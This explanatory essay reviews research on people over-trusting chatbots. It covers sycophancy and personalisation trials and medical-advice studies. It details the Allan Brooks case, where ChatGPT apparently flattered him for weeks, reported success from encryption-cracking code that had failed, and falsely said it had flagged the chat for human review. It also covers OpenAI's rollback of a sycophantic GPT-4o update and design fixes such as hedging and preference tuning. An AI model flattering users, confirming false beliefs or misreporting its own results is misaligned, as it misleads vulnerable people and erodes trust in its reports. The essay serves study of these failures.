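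A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three chatbots, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, typically because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. So at least some users can tell flattery from objectivity when they can compare them, but most people use one chatbot at a time and don't make that comparison.

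### Chatbots that know the user

Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, which might make their advice more convincing. In the British trial, giving GPT-4o people's questionnaire answers and demographic details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind study of personalisation. Its 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had summaries of the earlier sessions, another had a profile of the user drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

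After the last session, the researchers tested whether participants would accept plainly wrong answers. A chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that a bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. People who had used a personalised chatbot did not accept significantly more impossible suggestions than the others, although the data don't rule out an increase of about half a suggestion per person. This is one of the few direct tests of over-reliance in these trials, but it concerned household objects, and people who can recognise an impossible use for a paper clip may still not recognise a baseless theory about their boss.

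Personalisation even seemed to make people less likely to follow advice at first. After one session, both personalised groups reported following less advice than the group with the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot with a memory had no stored information to use in that session, so knowledge of the user can't explain its result. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions for personalising replies may have been responsible.

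Over the five days, participants in all three groups became more likely to follow the chatbot's advice and rated the chatbot as more competent. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Familiarity may therefore matter more than personalisation. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions every day. Five days is also short compared with the months of conversation that a commercial chatbot can store.

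### Medical advice, where answers can be checked

Over-trust is easier to detect in medicine because doctors can often establish whether advice is right. In a 2025 study, Shruthi Shekar and colleagues at MIT asked 300 people without medical training to judge replies to health questions. Doctors had written some of the replies, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had generated the rest, which physicians had sorted by accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell which replies came from AI. They rated the inaccurate AI replies about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies, and many said they would follow the inaccurate ones.

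That result comes much closer to showing over-trust, because the participants trusted answers that physicians had judged poor. But the study measured only what people said they would do, and GPT-3 made many more errors than current models do.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found in a trial published in 2026 that better models do not remove the problem. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right kind of care in 56.3% of cases, compared with under 44.2% for people using them. People with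 a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question.

Over-trust can't be the main explanation for that gap. Participants often left out important symptoms, and in many conversations the model's replies included a relevant condition that the person then left out of the final answer. Some participants would have done better to rely on the chatbot more. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users.

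The same weakness is likely to affect personal advice, but it would be harder to detect. A doctor can find out that a patient left out a symptom, but nobody has a full description of Nadia's office to check her account against.

### When following advice is over-trust

People may follow a chatbot's advice because it is good. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular human replies to 50 posts on a Reddit self-discipline forum with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. People who give advice in their work, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, ranked the replies without knowing who had written them. They ranked both models above the top human reply, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. Following such advice is hardly gullible, even though the rankings are only opinions about how it reads and nobody tested whether it worked.

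A high rate of following can therefore come from two very different kinds of user. If g is the share of advice that is good, then

share followed = g × (share of good advice followed) + (1 − g) × (share of bad advice followed)

The overall rate at which people follow a chatbot's advice doesn't show whether they can tell good advice from bad. Suppose 90% of the advice is good. A user who follows 80% of the good advice and 30% of the bad follows 75% overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3), the same as a user who follows 75% of the advice regardless of its quality. To distinguish these users, researchers would have to vary the quality of the advice at random and measure how much less often people follow the bad advice.

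Landes and colleagues ran a similar experiment with moral advice in 2026. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the experiment varied how well an AI justified its advice and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice. This is good evidence against the idea that people accept whatever a chatbot tells them. But readers can see a bad justification for themselves. The experiment is less reassuring about errors they have no way to spot, such as a false claim about a partner's motives that comes with a fluent, reasonable-sounding justification.

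Other experiments have found people more compliant. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) cites one in which ChatGPT advised people on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. When its advice favoured the sacrifice, most agreed. In another, people lied more for money after reading AI advice that encouraged dishonesty. The lying may not reflect trust, since someone who already wants the money can use the advice as an excuse.

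A trial also needs a group that gets no advice, because people often do what they would have done anyway. If a chatbot tells Nadia to talk to her boss when she has already arranged a meeting, she may report following advice that changed nothing. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included such a group. Participants made a donation decision with real financial consequences after discussing it with an AI, discussing it with another person, or getting no advice. They rated the AI as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ significantly between the three groups. High ratings for an adviser don't prove that it changed anyone's behaviour, at least on a matter like charity, where many people have settled habits.

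Researchers could vary the reason a chatbot gives for a harmless suggestion, since it would be unethical to give people bad advice about their marriages. For example, a chatbot could advise Nadia to update her CV, telling her either that her company has announced job cuts or that the chatbot has "calculated" that she will lose her job in March. If she were just as likely to update it after the invented prediction as after the news of job cuts, and more likely than if she had received no advice, that would be evidence that she was treating the prediction as knowledge.

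## Allan Brooks and the chatbot that confirmed a false discovery

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. He spent about 300 hours on the conversation in 21 days. He asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and each time ChatGPT falsely assured him that it was.

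Brooks gave his full chat history to Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times. DT Next reprinted their August 2025 investigation as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full chats. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports his findings.

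### From pi to a spy story

Brooks already trusted ChatGPT. He had used it for recipes, for advice during his divorce, and to find out whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. "I always felt like it was right," he told Hill and Freedman. His account fits the idea that people who get good answers about everyday facts come to trust a chatbot on harder questions, but one man's recollection can't confirm it.

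On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms, and it did so correctly. He then remarked that current modelling methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, identified this as the point where ChatGPT began to shift from accurate answers to flattery.

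ChatGPT soon called Brooks's vague idea about time and numbers "revolutionary" and named it "chronoarithmics". In this theory, numbers are not static but can "emerge" over time. The mathematician Terence Tao told the Times that the theory blurred technical terms with looser meanings of the same words. Such a theory is hard to refute because few of its claims are precise enough to be false.

Brooks, who had not finished high school, was sceptical. Eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. When Brooks wanted proof, ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack encryption. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success anyway, and Brooks lacked the expertise to notice.

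That false result made Brooks's hobby seem urgent, because anyone who could break encryption could threaten banks and governments. ChatGPT urged him to warn people, drafted the messages and suggested that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn. He wrote to security professionals and to agencies including the US National Security Agency, and phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Meanwhile he skipped meals, slept less and neglected his work.

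Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof. Busy officials ignore messages from strangers whether or not the strangers are right, so the silence from the rest meant little. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable".

### Why 50 reality checks did not help

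Brooks later sued OpenAI, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) reproduces some of ChatGPT's replies. On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop. It denied this and said he had already "cracked 1024-bit keys", which he believed only because ChatGPT had told him so. On 19 May he said his brother thought he was experiencing some sort of mania. ChatGPT assured him that he was not, partly by treating his requests for outside checks as evidence: "You've asked for peer review, verification, and expert opinion".

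Each reply depended on as much of the conversation so far as the system could take in. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, so ChatGPT wrote over nine-tenths of the conversation. Whenever he asked if the discovery was real, ChatGPT drew on a conversation full of statements that it was. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on the scene they are in. ChatGPT's memory feature also carried information from one chat to the next, so a new chat would not necessarily have given Brooks a fresh start.

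In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a long conversation history. They took real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and had various models write the next reply. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, by about four percentage points, after controlling for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way in the conversation.

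As with Nadia's suspicions about her colleagues, repeated reassurance from one source is worth much less than it seems. Suppose a chatbot always confirms a sound theory and confirms an unsound one half of the time. Suppose there is also a chance c that this particular conversation has become locked into its story, so that the chatbot will confirm anything. After n confirmations, the odds that the theory is sound should rise by a factor of

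1 / (c + (1 − c) / 2ⁿ)

The table compares fully independent answers (c = 0) with a conversation that has an even chance of being locked in (c = 0.5).

| Confirmations | Factor if the answers are independent | Factor if the chat may be locked in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | just under 2 |
| 50 | about a quadrillion | just under 2 |

If the theory started with a one-in-a-million chance of being sound, 50 confirmations from the possibly locked-in chat would raise that chance to two in a million at most. Two confirmations from independent sources would raise it more. Asking the same chat again can't help much, because all its answers depend on the same unknown, whether the conversation has gone wrong.

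### How a second chatbot helped

Late in the exchange, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether the discovery could have been a hallucination. It replied, "The work is sound." He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which he used for work, and it rated the chance that the claims were true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks went back to ChatGPT, which eventually answered that the discovery was false.

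Gemini was also susceptible to such stories, despite its success with Brooks. Hill and Freedman gave parts of the original conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and had each write the next reply. Both went along with the story much as ChatGPT had, even though they received fewer than 20 messages of context. When Brooks consulted Gemini himself, he presented the entire claim in his first message, so the conversation contained no earlier praise for it.

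Even so, Gemini's answer was only an opinion. A chatbot might give the same low figure to every amateur who announces a breakthrough, including the rare one who is right. A better test would have been for someone else to multiply two secret primes and give Brooks only the product, because keys of the kind he thought he had cracked typically depend on how hard it is to recover the primes. Anyone with a little patience can find that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but no publicly known method could practically do this for an ordinary 1024-bit key. If Brooks's program had returned the right primes, multiplying them would have proved it. The federal mathematician who asked for proof was offering him a chance to run a test like this.

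Despite Brooks's experience, AI systems now prove real theorems, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Many of those proofs are written in a form that can be verified by a proof checker such as Lean, a program that tests every logical step and is unaffected by flattering conversation. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what its author claims, and they have to run the checker themselves. If Brooks had asked ChatGPT whether the check had passed, he would have been relying on the same source again. Tao warned that a language model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat".

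ChatGPT continued to make things up after Brooks had stopped believing in the discovery. It told him it had reported their conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it could not do. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet he told Nolan that the claim was convincing enough to make him wonder whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. He asked the company, which confirmed that ChatGPT had not.

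### The update OpenAI had just withdrawn

About a week before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it was too agreeable. According to the company's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and realised by Sunday the 27th that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

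OpenAI trains its models using several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

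Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". But the automated tests generally looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI decided to go ahead. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add such tests, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to give testers' judgement more weight.

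Brooks presumably talked to the restored version, so the withdrawn update alone can't explain his case. Adler ran OpenAI's classifiers, programs that label text, on one of the conversations. They flagged 83% of more than 200 ChatGPT messages for over-validation and 86% for unwavering agreement. The complaint reproduces these figures, but they come without a comparison to ordinary chats, and Adler noted that the rates varied between conversations. He told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system.

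In August 2025 OpenAI announced reminders to take breaks and better detection of distress, and released GPT-5, which was meant in part to be less sycophantic. In later tests for *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour at a rate of 50.3%, compared with 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. Both rates are far higher than they would be in everyday use because the researchers chose harmful conversations. Progress was also uneven, since GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, had a lower rate of 32.3%.

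### What the lawsuit alleges

Brooks is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* lists claims of defective and negligent design, failure to warn, and unfair competition. His complaint alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing short and designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic, knowing that some users would develop depression or psychosis.

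The transcript shows that ChatGPT flattered and misled Brooks, and OpenAI has admitted launching an overly agreeable update despite its testers' doubts. Neither fact proves that the company knew its product would cause psychosis, or that the design caused what happened to Brooks.

The complaint presents ChatGPT's later list of the harm Brooks had suffered as a sign that OpenAI knew about his condition. But a model can generate a confession the same way it generates praise, by continuing in the direction the user has set. The complaint also credits "OpenAI's own research" with the finding that sycophantic AI makes people less willing to repair a conflict, but that finding comes from the experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues described earlier.

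On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including Brooks's, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). More suits followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new private suits that the lawyers expect to join the group, and separate suits by eight state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of encouraging delusions, among other things. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still treated it as an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

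### What one case can establish

The Brooks case shows that a chatbot can confirm a false belief for weeks, even when the user repeatedly asks whether it is true. This one case is enough to show that asking a chatbot for a reality check is not a reliable safeguard. It doesn't show how common this is, or what would have happened to Brooks without ChatGPT.

Experts disagree about whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chats, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She also thought it significant that he was using cannabis, which can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked it for decades without psychological problems. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional, but met him only after the belief had ended.

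Psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. Brooks only partly fits this definition, because he dismissed his brother's doubts but abandoned the discovery soon after Gemini contradicted it. His case may be better evidence about over-trust than about psychosis, since he believed something false largely because he trusted its source.

### Do chatbots cause delusions?

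Nobody knows how common chatbot-linked delusions are. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 of 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Pulitzer Center notes that OpenAI warned this estimate may change significantly. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, cautions that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good.

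Even an exact count would not show how many of these people became ill because of ChatGPT. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide. If ChatGPT's users were typical, more than two million of them would have it even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mental health.

The 2026 studies are more detailed, but they do not provide a rate either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm and whose chats showed evidence of delusions. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. The paper also cites Olsen and colleagues, who reviewed psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role. They could have missed patients whose psychiatrists never asked about chatbots.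 The rate of distorted beliefs in the analysis of Claude conversations is not a substitute, because a distorted belief need not be a clinical delusion.

Researchers quoted by Columbia Magazine have no reason to think chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. They suspect the reported cases involve people who were already close to serious mental illness. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* takes a similar view and quotes the psychiatrist Sakata, who wants doctors to ask about AI use as they ask about alcohol or sleep.

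Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop that might make matters worse, in which the chatbot's tendency to agree and the user's biases reinforce each other while the user becomes more attached to the chatbot and more isolated from other people. They think this loop can help bring on symptoms as well as maintain them. Their simulations show that the loop can occur under their assumptions, but not how often it happens to real people.

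Chatbots might also accompany some delusions without causing them. People have long built new technology into their delusions. A 1919 account described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Mania can make people sleep little and talk for hours, so a 14-hour day with ChatGPT could be a symptom rather than a cause. Brooks had no psychiatric history, but that does not rule out mania, because everyone who develops it has a first episode.

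Researchers could distinguish these explanations by following heavy chatbot users and similar people who rarely use chatbots, starting before any of them became ill. If chatbots cause new cases, first episodes should be more common among the heavy users. If chatbots only change the subject of delusions that people would have had anyway, the two groups should become ill equally often, but more of the heavy users' delusions would be about AI.

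## Changes to chatbots meant to calibrate trust

Designers have tried to calibrate trust by making chatbots express doubt, cite sources, show warnings, slow people down or stop giving verdicts. Several of these changes lead people to follow fewer wrong answers, but they often take extra time or make people reject right answers too. Nearly all the tests used questions with a known answer, so they are weaker evidence about what a chatbot should do when Nadia asks whether to leave her job.

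### Putting doubt into words

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. In one group, half of the AI's answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half opened with general doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

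| What participants saw | Same answer when the AI was right | Same answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person doubt on half of the answers | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| General doubt on half of the answers | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 35.3% |

When the chatbot expressed doubt in the first person, people relied less on its wrong answers without relying less on its right ones. This raised their overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Doubt expressed in general terms produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, but mainly because this AI was wrong so often.

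Kim and colleagues added the doubt at random, so a right answer was as likely to carry it as a wrong one. The cost of this shows up within the groups. When an answer carried general doubt, people were 15 percentage points less likely to follow it if it was wrong, but also 12 points less likely to follow it if it was right. If g is the share of the AI's answers that are right, random doubt changes accuracy by about

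15(1 − g) − 12g

percentage points. This is positive only if g is below about 56%. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall by about nine points, assuming that people reacted in the same way. First-person doubt did less damage, costing three or four points on right answers and saving about eight on wrong ones, but it too would do harm on balance if the AI were usually right.

First-person doubt also made people less keen to use the system. They rated their desire to use it at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no doubt. A company that competes for users may therefore be reluctant to have its chatbot express doubt this way. Of the 186 people who saw either kind of doubt, 102 took it to mean that the AI had trouble answering the question, as a designer would hope. A few were more cynical, and one thought the doubt was there to "absolve it of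 responsibility" for errors.

The way a chatbot words its confidence strongly affects whether people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question when they could look it up instead. They relied on it 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But people evidently discard answers that begin with "I'm not sure", which is an overreaction if the answer has a 60% chance of being right.

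### Matching the doubt to the answer

A chatbot's expressions of doubt are more useful if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether the models' probabilities could identify those answers. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the probability the model gave each option. For short answers, they had the model judge whether its own answer was true and measured the probability it gave to "true".

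Across several experiments, 301 people read the models' answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer between 75% and 78% of the time.

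Steyvers and colleagues next had the models write explanations with low, medium or high confidence and at different lengths. People judged answers more likely to be correct when the explanations sounded more confident or were longer, though the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A designer who adds reasoning to justify an answer may therefore increase users' trust without giving them better grounds for it.

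To see what matched wording would do, the researchers kept only those estimates where the wording happened to fit the model's internal probability. They measured calibration by sorting people's estimates into bands and calculating

error = Σ (nᵦ / N) · |average estimateᵦ − share rightᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of estimates in band b and N is the total. If a chatbot gets 60 of 100 questions right and people are 90% confident in every answer, the error is 30 percentage points. Now suppose the chatbot's wording leads them to be 90% confident in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% confident in the other 50, of which 15 are right. The error is zero, though the chatbot still gets only 60 questions right.

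Matched wording reduced this error, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly themselves. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if a person knows or can find a better one, and these people usually lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

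A chatbot could also state its confidence as a number. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which displaying an AI's numerical confidence improved people's performance, but they also cite research showing that even experts often misread such figures. Steyvers and colleagues note that the confidence a model states when asked is less accurate than its internal probabilities.

Personal questions are harder still. Researchers established that a model's probabilities are informative by comparing them with answer keys, and there is no answer key for whether Nadia's boss wants her gone. Software could still read off a model's probability that he does, just as it would for a trivia answer. But if the chatbot then wrote "I'm 80% confident he wants you gone," it could sound modest while being falsely precise. It would be more accurate to write that it has heard only her side and can't know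 what he wants.

### Warnings, sources and tone

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. In a review, Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students worked on diagnoses with ChatGPT. Students who saw the warning followed ChatGPT's advice about as often as those who did not. In another study in the review, people became more sceptical of AI in general but were just as influenced by particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

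A disclaimer shown under every answer is true of the chatbot as a whole but doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right. If the same notice appears under all of them, each still has a 10% chance of being wrong. Now suppose a targeted warning appears on six of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones. An answer with the warning has a 40% chance of being wrong (6 in 15), and one without it has a chance of about 5% (4 in 85), so people would know which answers most need checking.

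Users also learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary, which researchers call alarm fatigue. More specific information seems to work better. In a study that Blanchard and colleagues cite, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. For personal advice, a comparable notice might read "This chatbot can't know what your partner is thinking" and appear only when a user asks about that. This notice would need its own test because personal questions differ so much from the tasks in the study.

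Citing sources has more evidence in its favour. According to the same review, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without helping readers check it the way a link does.

But many people don't open the links. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked a link for only about a third of the answers, though they reported using the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some may have read just the titles. One participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, only 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened came from the chatbot's links. Participants also had a web search button, which may have been more convenient or seemed more independent.

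Yazan and colleagues found that a chatbot's accuracy had no measurable effect on whether people checked its answers elsewhere. People were more likely to check if they trusted chatbots less or thought a question would be hard for a chatbot. Adding links or a search button may therefore mostly help people who were going to check anyway.

Changing a chatbot's tone is easier. The warm chatbot in that experiment gave the same information as the neutral one, but people had roughly twice the odds of agreeing with its wrong answers (p = 0.030). Warmth seemed to raise agreement with right answers by nearly as much, though that result could be due to chance (p = 0.057). So a cooler tone may make people rely less on right and wrong answers alike, without helping them tell the two apart. Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of questions people got right, perhaps because those who rejected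 the chatbot's wrong answer often picked another wrong one.

### Making people stop and think

Another approach is to make people do some of the work themselves. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways to do this with 400 participants. Each answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

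One group saw ordinary advice, and another saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. The last group saw the model's reasoning without its conclusion and had to work out the recommendation themselves. The table shows how often people switched to the advised answer when their first answer to a logic question differed from it.

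| Form of advice | Switched when the advice was right | Switched when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without the conclusion | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting made people less likely to follow wrong advice, and so did leaving out the conclusion. Both changes also seemed to make people less likely to follow right advice, though this could be chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two columns, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The researchers tested three changes on two kinds of task, so one result at that level could easily be luck. None of the changes improved the ratio for the jars.

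If the disclaimer did help, this need not contradict the study of medical students. Each person saw it only four times, too few to start ignoring it, and already had their own answer to fall back on. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last in long-term use.

The more demanding changes had clear drawbacks. When the advice about the jars left out its conclusion, people spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to the time they had spent on their first guess. Highlighting led people to rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. It may also have confused them, because a word can have a low probability just because the model might have phrased the sentence differently.

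In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of presenting a simulated AI's suggestions to people making decisions about nutrition. Some people had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy hard thinking.

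Asking users for their own answer first could backfire in a personal conversation. If a chatbot asks Nadia which way she is leaning before it replies, she has to think, but her answer also gives a sycophantic model a view to agree with. The software could avoid this by saving her answer without passing it to the model, and showing it to her beside the reply. She could then see whether the reply had given her a reason to change her mind.

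### Training chatbots to give fewer verdicts

All these changes leave the chatbot's answer largely the same. *LLMs as Oracles* instead tries to change what the chatbot gives people when they ask for a personal judgment. If someone asks "Should I do a PhD?", an oracular response recommends for or against it. A less oracular response might describe what PhD programmes involve or ask what the person hopes to get from one. Such a response can still be warm and informative.

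Their simpler method was to add a sentence to each prompt saying that the user wanted either to work the matter out alone, to get a fast answer, or to learn. They tried this on three large commercial models and four smaller open ones. Saying that the user wanted to work it out alone consistently reduced oracular responses, and saying that the user wanted a fast answer increased them. Saying that the user wanted to learn had mixed effects. A vaguer instruction to consider the user's long-term goals did not help significantly.

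The researchers also let each model choose which of the three goals applied before it replied. The commercial models chose "fast answer" for 47% to 58% of the prompts, compared with 0% to 8% for the open models. This may be one reason the commercial models gave more verdicts.

The other method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, so the researchers could use it only on the four open models. They collected 6,821 personal requests that had received an oracular response, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less oracular alternative to each. They then trained the models to favour the alternatives with a technique called direct preference optimisation. For each pair, training tries to reduce

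loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b))])

Here a is the reply that sounds less like an oracle, and b is the original reply. The tuned model gives them probabilities p(a) and p(b), and the model before tuning gave them p₀(a) and p₀(b). The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1 here, controls how strongly training discourages the model from departing from its earlier behaviour. The loss falls as a becomes more likely relative to b than it was before tuning. The model learns when to withhold a verdict by training on thousands of pairs, so it does not need a rule for this.

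Fine-tuning reduced oracular responses about as much as the added sentence did. The main test used only requests that had originally received an oracular response, so some of the improvement could have come from chance variation between replies, but the researchers found the same pattern in a random sample of 600 requests. Gemini wrote the examples that the new replies were meant to resemble, and it also judged whether those replies were oracular. Its judgments agreed reasonably well with those of two people (kappa of 0.64 and 0.66), though a check by an unrelated model or more human raters would be stronger evidence.

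The less oracular replies scored lower on a reward model, a program that estimates how good a reply is, and the models that changed most scored lowest. For example, the tuned models asked more clarifying questions, and such replies scored lower. The scores may be a poor guide to what helps people in the long run, but a company that trained its models on them, or on approval ratings like those Claude users gave to distorting chats, could undo the change.

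The researchers then showed 198 people pairs of original and tuned replies, using only cases where tuning had made the reply less oracular. One group was asked which reply they preferred and chose the tuned one 46% of the time. Another group was asked which reply they would want if they meant to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation. They chose the tuned one 53.1% of the time, which did not differ significantly from an even split (p = 0.13).

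The two groups differed (p = 0.007), so people's choices depended on what they wanted the reply for. But this is weak evidence in favor of the replies designed to help people think, because people who wanted that help did not clearly prefer them. The raters were also judging answers to other people's questions, and the tuned models were small, so a better model might ask better questions.

Nobody has tested whether people who get less oracular replies ask for fewer verdicts, think more carefully or make decisions they are happier with. Someone who gets three questions instead of an answer may think them over or switch to a different chatbot.

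### What companies have promised and what their models do

In August 2025 OpenAI announced a change to how ChatGPT responds to questions about high-stakes personal decisions. The company wrote that if a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer.

OpenAI's later rules leave more to the model's judgment. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI used five values to reorganise its public description of how its models should behave. One of them is human agency, but the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and OpenAI treats a user's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of that intent. These can conflict when someone writes "Just tell me whether to leave him". The user has asked for a verdict, but concern for their agency might favour helping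 them reach their own.

Anthropic faces a similar tension in the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026. It wants Claude to express calibrated uncertainty and to encourage independent thinking over reliance, but it also objects to deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy.

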